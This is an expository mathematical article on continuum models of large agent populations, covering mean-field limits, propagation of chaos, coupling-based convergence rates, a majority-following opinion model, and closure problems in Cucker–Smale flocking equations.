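# Continuum models of large populations of agents: when they are accurate and what they leave out

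## From individual agents to a population density

A continuum model describes a large population of interacting agents by an equation for their density or their average state. The agents may be gas molecules, starlings, drivers, traders, robots or computer programs. A continuum model of traffic, for example, has an equation for the number of cars per kilometre of road rather than for each car. An agent-based model instead tracks every agent separately and updates each one by a rule for how it responds to the others. Both kinds of model often start from the same rule, in which case the continuum model approximates the agent-based one, and generally does so more accurately as the population grows.

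The plainest reason to use a continuum model is to save computation. If every agent responds to every other, a simulation of N agents has to work through N(N − 1)/2 pairs at each time step, which is about half a million pairs for a thousand agents and 500 billion for a million. The work of solving a continuum equation does not depend on N. Lerman, Galstyan and Hogg, in *Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems*, a survey of ways to model groups of simple robots, add that a simulation's results apply only to the parameter values used in it, so a designer may have to scan the whole range of values before drawing any conclusion. An equation with a few variables can often be solved on paper, and the solution shows which features of the individual robot affect the group.

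A density must be stored over all the states a single agent can be in, and Golse (2013), in *On the Dynamics of Large Particle Systems in the Mean Field Limit*, notes that equations for such a density are practical only when that space has few dimensions. On a grid with 100 cells in each direction, a density over positions on a plane takes 10,000 numbers, but a density over positions and velocities in three dimensions takes 10¹². For a flock of a few thousand birds, simulating each bird takes less computation than solving for the density.

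### Three levels of description

Mathematicians describe the same population at three levels. The microscopic description lists the state of each of the N agents, which for a flock means N positions and N velocities. The mesoscopic, or kinetic, description is a density f(t, x, v), the share of agents near position x with velocity close to v at time t, and a kinetic equation governs how f changes. The macroscopic, or hydrodynamic, description keeps only the density at each place, ρ(t, x) = ∫ f dv, and the mean velocity there, u(t, x) = (1/ρ) ∫ v f dv.

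Describing the population by a kinetic density discards which agent is which and whether two particular agents tend to move together. Taking hydrodynamic averages also discards the spread of velocities at each place. For example, two equal streams of pedestrians passing through each other at the same speed in opposite directions have a mean velocity of zero, as does a crowd standing still. If the overall density is the same, ρ and u are identical in the two cases, although the kinetic density differs.

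The step from agents to a kinetic density is also more widely valid than the step from that density to an equation for averages. *Mean field, hydrodynamic and graph limits for deterministic interacting particle systems* (Paul and Trélat, 2022) examines both steps for agents without noise whose influence on each other varies smoothly. The first step holds for all interactions of that kind, but the second holds only in special cases, such as an influence that is linear in the agents' states. Otherwise the equation for each average contains a higher average that is still unknown. For instance, the equation for the mean velocity contains the mean of the velocity squared. The modeller then needs a closure, an assumption that expresses the unknown average through the ones already in the equations. If the closure is wrong, a hydrodynamic model can be wrong even for an infinite population.

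### The general equation and its limit

Most of the theory concerns agents that obey an equation of this form, where xᵢ is the state of agent i:

dxᵢ/dt = (1/N) Σⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) + noise

The function K(x, y) is the influence of an agent in state y on an agent in state x. The noise is a separate random push for each agent. In a simple opinion model, K(x, y) = y − x, so every agent pulls every other towards its own view. The sum then equals the average opinion minus xᵢ, so each agent drifts towards the average.

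The limit depends on the factor 1/N. The sum has about N terms of similar size, so without the factor an agent among 10,000 would respond roughly a hundred times as strongly as an agent among 100, and large populations would not approach a common behaviour. With the factor, as Golse explains, the total influence on each agent stays of the same order however many agents there are, while the influence of any one agent on another shrinks in proportion to 1/N. In physics, one can obtain the factor by changing the unit of time. For people, animals or robots, it is an assumption that each agent responds to an average over the whole population, which a driver who watches only the car in front does not do.

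Giving each of the N agents weight 1/N at its current state produces a distribution called the empirical measure, which is like a histogram with infinitely thin bars. The sum in the equation is the average of K(xᵢ, y) over y in this distribution. An agent's motion therefore depends on the others only through the distribution, and swapping two of them does not affect it. Agents are called exchangeable if swapping them leaves the statistics of the population unchanged.

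As N grows, one expects the histogram to fill in and approach a smooth density f(t, x). An agent at x then moves with velocity V(t, x) = ∫ K(x, y) f(t, y) dy, plus its noise. No agents appear or vanish, so the density at a place changes only because agents flow in or out, and this gives

∂f/∂t = −∇·(f V) + D ∇²f

where D measures the strength of the noise. The term with V carries the density along, and the term with D spreads it out. The equation is the mean-field limit of the agents' equations. It is nonlinear, because V itself depends on f: the population moves in a field of its own making. Jabin and Wang, in *Mean Field Limit for Stochastic Particle Systems*, call the version with noise a McKean–Vlasov equation, and they note that the classical proofs essentially require a K whose value changes at most in proportion to a change in the agents' states. Forces that blow up when two agents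 touch fall outside those proofs.

Noise changes what this limit means. Golse shows that without noise, the empirical measure of a finite population already solves the density equation exactly, for any N. The only error then comes from replacing the N initial point masses with a smooth density, and the accuracy of the approximation depends on how fast that error grows. With noise, the agents also receive random pushes that do not fully cancel across a finite population, so the empirical measure stays random and only its limit is deterministic.

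The argument so far holds only if the agents move almost independently when N is large. If groups of them moved together by chance, the histogram would stay lumpy however large N was. A property called propagation of chaos rules this out. It means that if agents start out independent, their states at any fixed later time approach independence as N grows. Chaintron and Diez (2022), in *Propagation of chaos*, show that for exchangeable agents this is equivalent to the convergence of the empirical measure to a single, non-random density. For well-behaved K, Lim and Teoh (2025), in *Abstract formulation of mean-field models and propagation of chaos*, give the standard bound on the rate, in which the mean squared distance between a real agent and an idealised independent one is at most a constant divided by N, where the constant depends on the length of time.

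### An example: agents that follow the majority

A small model shows the whole procedure. Each of N agents holds one of two opinions, +1 or −1. Let m be the average opinion, so that m = 1 means everyone holds +1, m = 0 means an even split, and the share of agents at +1 is (1 + m)/2. At each step a random draw picks one agent, who looks at m and adopts +1 with probability

p(m) = (1 + tanh(βm))/2

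and −1 otherwise. The function p is the agent's response function: the probability that it takes an action, given what it is shown of the others. The number β measures conformity. At β = 0 the agent tosses a fair coin whatever the others think, and at very large β it nearly always joins the majority. The population is fully mixed, in that every agent sees the average over all.

This is the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet, with atoms in place of agents and β as the inverse of temperature. Levin, Luczak and Peres (2007) analysed it in detail in *Glauber dynamics for the mean-field Ising model*. In their version the agent leaves its own opinion out of the average, which changes m by at most 1/N, so the difference disappears as N goes to infinity.

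One step can move m by 2/N in either direction. It rises if the draw picks an agent at −1, which has probability (1 − m)/2, and that agent then adopts +1. It falls if the draw picks an agent at +1, with probability (1 + m)/2, and that agent adopts −1. Writing T for tanh(βm), the expected change in one step is

(2/N) × [ (1 − m)(1 + T)/4 − (1 + m)(1 − T)/4 ] = (T − m)/N

Now let one unit of time be N steps, so that each agent gets one turn per unit on average. The expected change per unit of time is then T − m. The random part of the change is small: over one unit its variance is at most about 2/N, because the individual steps are so short. Dropping it gives the continuum model:

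dm/dt = tanh(βm) − m

Describing every agent would mean distinguishing 2ᴺ possible arrangements of opinions, but here the single number m is enough. With only two possible opinions, m determines the whole distribution, so the kinetic level and the level of averages coincide and no closure is needed. A number like m that summarizes the collective state is called an order parameter.

In a population of 100 agents with 75 at +1, m = 0.5. If β = 0.8, the next agent adopts +1 with probability 0.69. The agent is more likely than not to join the majority, but the majority shrinks because 0.69 is less than the 0.75 of the population already at +1. If β = 1.5, the probability is 0.82, and the majority grows. In general, a majority grows when the probability of adopting its opinion exceeds the fraction of agents who already hold it, which is the condition tanh(βm) > m.

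The fixed points of the equation, the values of m that stay constant over time, satisfy m = tanh(βm). The even split m = 0 is always a fixed point. Near zero, tanh(βm) ≈ βm, so dm/dt ≈ (β − 1)m, and small deviations from the even split shrink if β < 1 and grow if β > 1.

For β = 0.8, m = 0 is the only fixed point, since tanh(0.8m) is smaller than m for every positive m. It is stable, meaning that nearby states return to it, so the population stays disordered even though each agent leans towards the majority. A small majority shrinks at a rate of 0.2 per unit of time, and about 37% of it is left after five units.

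For β = 1.5 the even split is unstable, and a small majority grows at a rate of 0.5. Two more fixed points have appeared. Starting from m = 1 and repeatedly applying tanh(1.5m) gives 0.905, 0.876, 0.865, 0.861, and so on down to 0.859, and by symmetry −0.859 is also a fixed point. Both are stable, so the system is bistable, and at each of them about 93% of the agents hold the same opinion. The initial state, or chance, determines which opinion wins.

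At β = 1, the linear term vanishes and dm/dt ≈ −m³/3. The majority still decays, but very slowly. Starting from m = 0.5, m is about 0.12 after 100 units of time, whereas at β = 0.8 it would have fallen to around a billionth.

An outside push in favour of +1 can be modelled as a constant h added to the average that each agent sees, so that fixed points solve m = tanh[β(m + h)]. *Metastability for Glauber dynamics on the complete graph with coupling disorder* (2021) gives a formula for the largest h at which the opposing state still exists, which is about 0.14 at β = 1.5. A population settled near −0.86 stays in the opposing state under any weaker push. Under a stronger one it switches to favouring +1, and it does not switch back when the push is removed. The rule for a single agent shows neither the threshold nor the failure to return, as its response to h is smooth.

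### From gases to robots

The approach began with gases. In the 1870s Ludwig Boltzmann argued that following each molecule was both hopeless and unnecessary, and derived an equation for the density of molecules over position and velocity. He assumed that two molecules taken at random are statistically independent, a condition called molecular chaos. Chaintron and Diez recount that physicists disputed this assumption for years because Boltzmann's equation, unlike Newton's laws, does not work equally well backwards in time. In 1900 David Hilbert included the problem of rigorously deriving the behavior of continuous matter from that of atoms in his list of problems for the new century.

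The answer took 125 years. Oscar Lanford proved in 1975 that Boltzmann's equation follows from Newton's laws for short times, and *Hilbert's sixth problem* (Deng, Hani and Ma, 2025) completed the derivation from colliding spheres through Boltzmann's equation to the equations of fluids. In this derivation, the spheres shrink as their number grows so that the collision rate stays constant, and each collision strongly affects the two spheres involved. In the mean-field limit above, every agent acts weakly on every other. The theorem therefore does not carry over to agents that respond to a crowd, although its setting is more like that of agents that meet in pairs.

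The mean-field version comes from plasma physics. Electrons repel each other over long distances, so each one responds to a great many others. Anatoly Vlasov replaced these separate forces with the force from a smooth cloud of charge. He wrote his equation specifically for electrons, according to *Mean-Field Limits in Statistical Dynamics* (2022), and the name "Vlasov equation" now covers mean-field equations of classical mechanics generally. Paul and Trélat trace the systematic study of large N to Vlasov and to Douglas Hartree, who did the corresponding work for quantum systems.

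The mathematicians Mark Kac and Henry McKean extended the method to agents that don't follow Newton's laws. Kac replaced Newton's particles with a simpler system with random collisions, gave the first exact definition of chaos, and introduced the idea that it should propagate in time. In 1966 McKean extended this to particles that move at random with a drift that depends on the distribution of all the others. The method could then be used with any rule that included some randomness, provided the agents were exchangeable and each responded to the distribution of the rest.

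Biologists, engineers and economists have since taken up the tools, mostly in the last few decades. Models of animal groups typically combine attraction, repulsion and alignment between individuals, which *A review on attractive-repulsive hydrodynamics for consensus in collective behavior* (2016) lists as the first principles of swarming. Lerman and colleagues describe equations for robots that gather objects or work in pairs, and for software agents that choose between two strategies. In their introduction to a recent volume on multi-agent systems, Albi, Almi and colleagues also list applications to road traffic, pedestrians, finance and epidemics. Birds and traders do not conserve momentum or energy, as Chaintron and Diez point out, so modellers have had to find other constraints to replace the conservation laws used in physics.

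The proofs also lagged behind the applications. *Kinetic hierarchy and propagation of chaos in biological swarm models* (2011) called the rigorous link between individuals and kinetic equations for swarms "mostly open". *Swarming dynamics of a model for biological groups in two dimensions* distinguishes between continuum models derived from a model of individuals and those written down directly. Both kinds are common. One can measure the error of a derived model against the population of agents it came from, but can test a model written down directly only against data.

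### How many agents, for how long, and for which quantities

The number of agents N needed for a continuum model to be accurate can be surprisingly small. Lerman and colleagues cite a model of task allocation in ants in which the average equations and the full random model agreed quantitatively with as few as ten ants, and a robot study that found agreement with simulations at 16 to 24 robots. They also warn that fluctuations can become large near a phase transition, a point such as β = 1 where the collective behaviour changes in kind. In the majority-following model, a finite population makes this transition gradually over a range of β. *The mixing time evolution of Glauber dynamics for the mean-field Ising model* (2008) gives the width of that range as the order of 1/√N, or about 0.1 for a hundred agents. A hundred agents may therefore be too few at β = 1.05, even though ten may be plenty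 at β = 0.3.

The equation's accuracy also depends on how long it has to hold. In the continuum model at β = 1.5, a population at m = 0.86 stays there forever. A finite population will eventually cross to −0.86 by chance, although Levin and colleagues show that the number of steps before its starting side stops mattering grows at least exponentially with N. A crossing is a real possibility with ten agents, but with a million it would take longer than anyone will wait.

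Finally, a model may be accurate for one quantity and useless for another. If the same population starts at an exactly even split, with β = 1.5, the continuum equation stays at m = 0. By symmetry, the average of m over many repeated runs is also 0, so the equation predicts this average correctly. But hardly any single run stays near 0. A chance imbalance of order 1/√N grows at a rate of 0.5, and after roughly ln N units of time (about 7 for a thousand agents, 14 for a million) most runs are moving toward 93% agreement, half of them on each side.

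## How fast a finite population approaches its continuum limit

Propagation of chaos describes what happens as N goes to infinity. Using a continuum model for a flock of 500 birds requires a bound on the error at N = 500 that holds for as long as the model will run. Such bounds exist for exchangeable agents in a fully mixed population if the influence function K is Lipschitz, meaning that a change in the agents' states changes K by at most a fixed multiple of that change. Networks and unequal agents need separate arguments.

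An example in Gottlieb, *The propagation of molecular chaos by Markov transitions*, shows why some condition of this kind is necessary. Each agent is at 0 or 1. If all are at 0, they stay there, but if even one is at 1, they all move to 1. In a population of a million, moving one agent changes the empirical measure by one part in a million and reverses the outcome, so no equation for the density can predict the outcome. Gottlieb proves that chaos propagates exactly when, for large N, the later distribution is a continuous function of the starting one. To get a rate of convergence, mathematicians usually assume the stronger Lipschitz condition, whose constant limits how fast errors can grow.

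### The coupling proof

The standard proof compares each real agent with an imaginary twin. Mischler, Mouhot and Wennberg (2011) date this coupling method to the 1970s in *A new approach to quantitative propagation of chaos*, and Chaintron and Diez name the basic theorem after McKean. The method's usual form comes from lectures by Alain-Sol Sznitman, and Guérin (2026) still bases a course on them in *Stochastic interacting particle systems*.

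The real agents obey the general equation given earlier, with states Xᵢ. Twin i has state Yᵢ. It starts in the same place as agent i and receives exactly the same random pushes, but it responds to the limiting density f instead of to the other agents:

dYᵢ/dt = V(t, Yᵢ) + noiseᵢ

V is again the average of K over f. The twins do not interact, so they are independent, and each has density f at every time. The remaining step is to show that the real agents stay close to their twins.

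Subtracting one equation from the other cancels the noise. The gap Xᵢ − Yᵢ then changes at the rate

(1/N) Σⱼ [K(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) − K(Yᵢ, Yⱼ)] + [(1/N) Σⱼ K(Yᵢ, Yⱼ) − V(t, Yᵢ)]

The sum over differences of K comes from gaps that already exist. Suppose changing either argument of K changes its value by at most L/2 times the size of that change. Then the sum is at most L/2 times the agent's own gap plus L/2 times the average gap. Since the agents are exchangeable, they all have the same expected gap g(t), so the expected contribution is at most L g(t).

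The last bracket is a sampling error, the difference between an average over N independent draws from f and the exact mean. Its typical size is s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of K(Yᵢ, Yⱼ) over the possible values of Yⱼ. (The term j = i, in which an agent meets itself, adds only something of order 1/N.) Together this gives

dg/dt ≤ L g + s/√N, with g(0) = 0

Gronwall's inequality states that a quantity obeying such a bound never exceeds the solution of the corresponding equation. Therefore

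g(T) ≤ (s/√N) × (e^(LT) − 1)/L

The error is at most of order e^(LT)/√N. Sampling introduces an error of order 1/√N, and the interaction can amplify it exponentially.

The table shows this bound for L = 1 and s = 1. The table's last column gives the exact expected gap in a simple opinion model with the same L and s, in which K(x, y) = (y − x)/2. The opinions start normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, and the noise is just strong enough to maintain that spread.

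| Time T | Bound, N = 1,000 | Bound, N = 1,000,000 | Actual gap in the opinion model, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.054 | 0.0017 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 0.15 | 0.090 |
| 10 | 700 | 22 | 0.14 |

Two agents picked at random in this model differ by about 2.3 on average, so a bound of 4.7 is useless. Keeping the bound below 0.1 requires about 300 agents at T = 1, 2.2 million at T = 5, and 49 billion at T = 10.

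The actual gap at T = 5 is about fifty times smaller than the bound. The proof uses only how much K changes when its input changes, so it gives the same bound for attraction, which pulls the agents together, as for repulsion. In this model only the average opinion wanders, because the random pushes do not quite cancel, and the gap eventually grows like √(T/N).

In other models the exponential growth does occur. The majority-following agents in the earlier example jump between two opinions, so they must be paired with their twins differently. *Propagation of chaos and moderate interaction for a piecewise deterministic system* (2019) does this for agents that change direction at random moments. It makes each agent and its twin jump at the same times and matches their new directions as closely as possible.

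For majority-followers the pairing is simple. Let each agent act at random times, once per unit of time on average. It draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and adopts +1 if u is below p(m). Its twin acts at the same moment with the same u, but uses the m of the continuum equation. Afterwards they disagree only if u lies between the two values of p. The slope of p is at most β/2, and from this one can show that the expected share q of agents who disagree with their twins satisfies

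dq/dt ≤ (β − 1) q + β/(2√N)

For β = 0.8, q never exceeds 2/√N, which is 6% for a thousand agents, however long the model runs. For β = 1.5, the bound grows like e^(0.5t) and passes 100% after about six units of time. A population that starts at an even split does depart from the continuum solution on about that timescale, which was calculated earlier as ln N units.

The coupling method extends beyond the basic equation. *Particle method for the numerical simulation of the path-dependent McKean-Vlasov equation* (2022) applies it to agents whose motion depends on their own past, and *Propagation of chaos in mean field networks of FitzHugh-Nagumo neurons* (2022) applies it to neurons modeled with two variables each. But the method needs a natural way to give each agent and its twin the same randomness, and Lim and Teoh note that this may not exist in models with jumps or collisions. Mischler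 and colleagues found that coupling seemed to fail for grains that lose energy in collisions while a heat bath keeps them moving. They instead obtained a convergence rate by directly comparing how the probability distributions evolve.

### Different rates for different quantities

The coupling bound compares one agent's path with its twin's, and the two differ by about 1/√N. The probability distribution of a single agent converges faster. *Hierarchies, entropy, and quantitative propagation of chaos for mean field diffusions* (Lacker, 2021) reviews results in which this distribution is within order 1/N of f. The two rates are compatible because the agent is displaced to one side about as often as to the other, so over many runs the histogram of where it ends up hardly changes.

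Predicting the whole distribution in a single run is harder. The error is commonly measured by the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. For N agents in a space of d dimensions, this distance is generally of order 1/√N if d = 1, but N^(−1/d) if d is 3 or more. With a million agents, N^(−1/d) is 0.01 for positions in three dimensions and 0.1 for positions and velocities together, where d = 6. Halving the error takes 4 times as many agents in one dimension and 64 times as many in six.

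Lacker and Le Flem (2022), in *Sharp uniform-in-time propagation of chaos*, point out that the error shrinks slowly in high dimensions because N points fill the space poorly, not because the agents interact. Coupling gives the same order of error as for independent samples. But for a single average, such as the share of a flock inside a given region, the typical error in one run is of order 1/√N in any dimension.

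The continuum limit approximates the mean of such an average over many runs even more closely, with an error of order 1/N. Suppose we want a smooth function F of the average state, which deviates from its limit by a random amount ε of typical size 1/√N. To leading order, F changes by its slope times ε plus half its curvature times ε². Over many runs, positive and negative values of ε nearly cancel, but ε² is never negative and has a mean of order 1/N. For a thousand agents, the scale of the error is therefore about 3% in one run and 0.1% in the mean of many. One can also calculate the 1/N term and add it to the continuum equation.

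These distinctions explain why different rates are called optimal in the literature. Mischler and colleagues give 1/√N for the coupling method and 1/N for certain collision models, and explain that the two results use different distances.

### The joint behaviour of k agents

A pair of robots may have to meet, or ten drivers may brake together. Such events depend on the joint distribution of several agents, which the continuum model replaces with independent draws from f. Lacker measures the error with the relative entropy of the true distribution P with respect to the approximation Q:

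H(P | Q) = ∫ P log(P/Q)

The relative entropy H of P with respect to Q is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of the logarithm of the ratio of the outcome's probability under P to its probability under Q. It is zero only if P and Q are the same. If H is small, an observer needs on the order of 1/H independent samples from P to tell that they do not come from Q. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities of any event under P and Q differ by at most √(H/2).

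Lacker proved that the relative entropy between the joint distribution of k agents out of N and its continuum limit is of order (k/N)², provided it is of that order at the start. The continuum limit therefore gives the probability of any event involving only those k agents with an error of at most order k/N. Earlier proofs gave a relative entropy of order k/N, and hence an error of at most order √(k/N). For ten agents in a thousand, ignoring constants, the bound on the error falls from 10% to 1%.

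The earlier proofs bounded the relative entropy of the entire population, which stays of order 1 as N grows, and assigned a group of k agents a share of about k/N. This overestimates the error in small groups, because part of the total comes from dependence between groups. Lacker instead derives one inequality for each group size:

dHₖ/dt ≤ C k³/N² + γk (Hₖ₊₁ − Hₖ)

Here Hₖ is the relative entropy for k agents, and γ measures the strength of the interaction. The rest of the population affects the k agents differently from the mean field only to the extent that their states help predict the state of one more agent, and Hₖ₊₁ − Hₖ bounds this effect. Working through the chain of inequalities up to k = N gives Hₖ of order k³/N². The first pass shows that the agents are almost uncorrelated, and a second pass uses this to improve the order to k²/N².

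A Gaussian example shows that no better rate is possible in general. All agents start at 0, and each moves at the rate −aXᵢ − b × (average of the others), plus noise. Their states are jointly normal at all times, so one can calculate their distribution exactly. An agent with a high state pushes the others slightly lower, and in the long run the correlation between any two agents is about −b/((a + b)N). For normal variables with such weak correlations, H is roughly the sum of the squared correlations over all pairs, up to a constant factor. There are about k²/2 pairs and each contributes something of order 1/N², so H is of order k²/N². With a = b, ten agents in a thousand have a relative entropy of about 0.000006, and the continuum model's probabilities for those ten agents are off by at most 0.2 percentage points.

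The proven rate is slower for rougher interactions. In *Quantitative estimates of propagation of chaos for stochastic systems with W^{−1,∞} kernels*, Jabin and Wang (2017) allow forces that blow up at short distances, as between vortices in a fluid, or that act at the instant one bird comes into another's view. They obtain an error of order 1/√N for a fixed number of agents, with a constant that grows exponentially in time, and write that this rate was "widely considered to be optimal". Lacker's theorem shows that it is not optimal for bounded or Lipschitz interactions, but he says the theorem does not extend beyond the mildest singularities.

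### Bounds that hold for all time

The factor e^(LT) disappears if something pulls agents and twins back together faster than the interaction separates them. If dg/dt ≤ −λg + s/√N with λ > 0, then g never exceeds s/(λ√N). In the opinion model, a weak pull towards zero is enough, because it stops the average opinion from drifting away. The earliest theorems of this kind, which Lacker and Le Flem review, covered agents that attract one another in a bowl-shaped potential.

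Noise can do the same job, since it blurs the difference between two distributions. A log-Sobolev inequality describes how effectively it does so. Write I for the average squared slope of log(P/Q), a quantity called the relative Fisher information. Noise of strength σ reduces the relative entropy at the rate (σ²/2) I, and the inequality states that

H ≤ η I

for some constant η, whatever P is. Noise then removes at least a fixed fraction of the relative entropy per unit of time. The constant η is small if Q is a single compact hump. It is large if Q has two humps with almost nothing between them, because noise takes a long time to carry agents across the gap.

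Lacker and Le Flem show that the (k/N)² rate holds for all time if f satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality at every moment with the same η, and if

σ⁴ > 8γη

This condition is easier to meet when the noise is strong, the interaction is weak (small γ) and the landscape keeps the agents in one compact group (small η). For σ⁴ between 4γη and 8γη, they prove a slower rate but do not know whether it is the true rate. The theorem does not apply when σ⁴ is below 4γη.

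With weak noise, an error bound that holds for all time can be impossible because the continuum equation has several steady states. Lacker and Le Flem's example is the Kuramoto model, in which oscillators pull one another toward the same phase. Above a critical coupling strength, the continuum model has a synchronized steady state for every possible common phase, and a population that starts in one of them stays there. In a finite population, random pushes slowly shift the common phase, just as they move the average opinion in the opinion model. After a time of order N, the phase could be anywhere on the circle. All these steady states satisfy a log-Sobolev inequality, so that inequality alone does not guarantee a bound for all time. Lacker and Le Flem also cite a proof that the error stays small for all time if one ignores the common phase and the population starts away from the unsynchronized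 state.

The majority-following model at β = 1.5 also has several steady states, but the consequences are milder. Near m = 0.86 the slope of tanh(βm) is only 0.39, so small deviations shrink, and the continuum equation fails only when one of the rare chance crossings described earlier occurs. The lack of a bound that holds for all time therefore hardly matters for a thousand agents that start near m = 0.86, though it matters much more for predicting the phase of a thousand oscillators.

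### Velocities, larger groups and strategies

Birds and vehicles are second-order systems: they have momentum, so forces and noise change their velocities directly and their positions only through those velocities. Noise therefore smooths out differences in position only indirectly, which makes it harder to prove bounds that hold for all time. *Uniform-in-time propagation of chaos for kinetic mean field Langevin dynamics* (2023) uses coupling for short times and exponential convergence to equilibrium for long ones. Gong, Wang and Xie (2024), in *Uniform-in-time propagation of chaos for second order interacting particle systems*, track relative entropy and Fisher information together, so that the decay of the first controls velocities and the decay of the second controls positions. Their result requires Lipschitz forces, strong noise and a single equilibrium.

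*Uniform-in-time propagation of chaos for Second-Order Consensus-Based Optimization* (Ha, Hoffmann and Kim, 2026) studies a swarm of points searching for the minimum of a function. Each point accelerates towards an average of all positions, weighted towards points where the function is lower. The noise on each point is proportional to its distance from that average, so it vanishes as the swarm converges, and no force holds the swarm as a whole in place. The usual coupling argument therefore fails over long times.

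Ha and colleagues separate the spread within the swarm from the motion of its centre and show that the spread shrinks exponentially. The constant L in Gronwall's inequality can then be replaced by a function L(t) that also shrinks, so the factor e^(LT) becomes the exponential of ∫ L(t) dt, which stays bounded as T grows. The mean squared gap is therefore at most C/N for all time. The result applies to the algorithm without the artificial confinement or cutoffs that some earlier proofs added, but only for a restricted range of parameters.

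In all these models, an agent's motion is a sum of separate influences from individual others, but an opinion may depend on what several people hold at once. Paul, Rossi and Trélat (2025), in *Multi-agent systems with multiple-wise interaction*, let each agent respond to groups of m others and prove propagation of chaos for any fixed m. Their bound grows over time at a rate that depends on how sensitive the response is. If the effects of changes in the m others add up, the growth factor is e^(L(1+m)T). With L = T = 1, this is about 7 for m = 1 and 148 for m = 4. If the largest single change limits the total response, the factor is e^(2LT) for every m. Convergence in N is again slower in higher dimensions, unlike in Lacker's result.

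Agents can also have a strategy as well as a position. In *Well-posedness and propagation of chaos for multi-agent models with strategies*, Baldi and Morandotti (2025) describe each agent's strategy as a probability distribution over possible behaviours, such as leading and following, which changes in response to the population. They prove by coupling that the agents converge to independent copies of a single typical agent, provided all the rules are Lipschitz. With a continuum of behaviours, an agent's state has infinitely many dimensions, so a rate like N^(−1/d) would give no useful bound. Their model assumes that agents adjust their strategies by a fixed rule, and allowing agents to plan ahead against one another leads to a different kind of equation.

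### The size of the constants

The constants in these theorems are rarely usable for a particular population. Lacker is unusual in giving explicit ones. If the force is no greater than about 0.7, the noise has unit strength, the agents start independently and T = 5, then γ = 1 and the theorem applies once N is at least 890. But the constant in front of (k/N)² contains a factor of e³⁰, or about 10¹³, so the formula guarantees the probabilities for a single agent to within one percentage point only when there are about three billion agents. Lacker notes that the constant is not optimal, and the Gaussian example, where a thousand agents give far greater accuracy, suggests that such formulas can greatly overestimate the number needed.

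Bounds that hold for all time avoid the exponential factor but depend on other quantities that are hard to obtain. Lacker and Le Flem's condition requires knowing η for the solution of the continuum equation, which is itself unknown. For the search algorithm, Ha and colleagues report that their constants get worse as the weighting becomes sharper, although sharp weighting brings the weighted average close to the true minimum. For animals or drivers, even L and s would have to come from measurements of how individuals respond to each other.

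The exponents are more useful than the constants. If the error in an average is of order 1/√N, it should halve when a simulation over the same period uses 400 agents instead of 100. Comparing the two runs tests whether the population is large enough for the theorem's rate to apply, and gives an estimate of the constant for that system and period.

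## From a density of agents to fluid equations

The convergence rates above apply to the kinetic density. For birds in three dimensions, that density depends on six coordinates, three for position and three for velocity, so modellers usually average again, over velocity, and keep only the local density ρ and the mean velocity u. The error of this second step depends on the closure, which here is an assumption about the spread of velocities at each place.

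### The Cucker–Smale model

The standard example is a flocking model that the mathematicians Felipe Cucker and Steve Smale introduced in 2007, as Choi, Ha and Li recount in *Emergent dynamics of the Cucker-Smale flocking model and its variants* (2016). Each agent has a position xᵢ and a velocity vᵢ, and it steers towards the velocities of the others:

dxᵢ/dt = vᵢ

dvᵢ/dt = (κ/N) Σⱼ r(|xᵢ − xⱼ|) (vⱼ − vᵢ)

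Here κ is the strength of the alignment, and the function r decreases with distance, for instance r(d) = 1/√(1 + d²). Two agents influence each other equally, so one gains the velocity the other loses, and the average velocity never changes. Kinetic energy falls as the differences in velocity shrink. *From particle to kinetic and hydrodynamic descriptions of flocking* (Ha and Tadmor, 2008) proves that if r falls off no faster than 1/d, the agents reach a common velocity and stay together from any starting state. If r falls off faster, only some starting states lead to a flock.

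Ha and Tadmor then derive the kinetic equation by assuming, as Boltzmann did, that any two agents are independent. In one dimension it is

∂f/∂t + v ∂f/∂x + ∂(F f)/∂v = 0

F(t, x, v) = κ ∫ r(|x − y|) ρ(y) [u(y) − v] dy

The term v ∂f/∂x describes agents moving at their own velocities, and F is the acceleration of an agent at x due to the rest of the population.

To get equations for averages, one multiplies the kinetic equation by a power of v and integrates over all velocities. Integrating it as it stands (the power zero) gives the conservation of agents:

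∂ρ/∂t + ∂(ρu)/∂x = 0

This contains the unknown u. Multiplying by v before integrating gives an equation for u:

∂(ρu)/∂t + ∂(ρu² + P)/∂x = κ ρ(x) ∫ r(|x − y|) ρ(y) [u(y) − u(x)] dy

The new unknown is P = ∫ (v − u)² f dv, the density times the variance of the velocities at x. In a gas this is the pressure. Multiplying by v² leads, after some rearrangement, to

∂P/∂t + ∂(uP + q)/∂x + 2P ∂u/∂x = −2κRP

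where R(x) = ∫ r(|x − y|) ρ(y) dy measures how many agents influence a place, and q = ∫ (v − u)³ f dv measures how lopsided the velocities are. The equation for q contains an average of fourth powers, and so on without end.

Each new unknown comes from the term v ∂f/∂x, which adds one more factor of v. The interaction adds no unknowns, because F is linear in v. The closure problem in this model therefore arises because the agents move. If they stayed in place and v stood for an opinion, the equations for ρ and u would be complete.

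Some conclusions can be proved without a closure. Ha and Tadmor calculate how fast the population loses energy, where the energy includes both the differences in mean velocity between places and the spread of velocities within each place. They show that both die away if the influence between the most distant agents does not fade too quickly over time. This proves that a flock forms but does not predict the positions of its members.

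### What the closures discard

The simplest closure sets P = 0, so that all agents at a place share one velocity. If P and q are zero everywhere at the start, they stay zero, and the closure is exact, until faster agents catch up with slower ones. Alignment also helps, since the term −2κRP shrinks any spread in velocity that arises.

The closure fails when streams of agents cross. Suppose r = 1 at every distance and κ = 0.5, and two equal groups, each half a unit wide, start centred at −1 and +1 and move towards each other at speed 1. The average velocity is zero, so each agent's speed decays as e^(−0.5t) and it travels 2 units before stopping. The groups pass through each other and end up having swapped places. An equation with only one velocity at each point cannot represent the overlap. In its usual solution, groups that meet merge and their opposite momenta cancel, so all the agents end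 up at 0.

Gas theory uses a different closure, called local equilibrium. Molecular collisions quickly turn the velocities at each place into a bell curve, known as a Maxwellian, whose width gives the temperature. A bell curve is symmetric, so q = 0 and the equations for ρ, u and P are complete. This closure keeps the variance and discards the rest of the distribution's shape. While the two groups overlap, half the agents at a place move right at speed w and half move left at speed w. A bell curve with the same variance would have 38% of them moving slower than w/2, but none do. The Cucker–Smale model doesn't correct this error, because alignment narrows the spread of velocities without turning their distribution into a bell curve.

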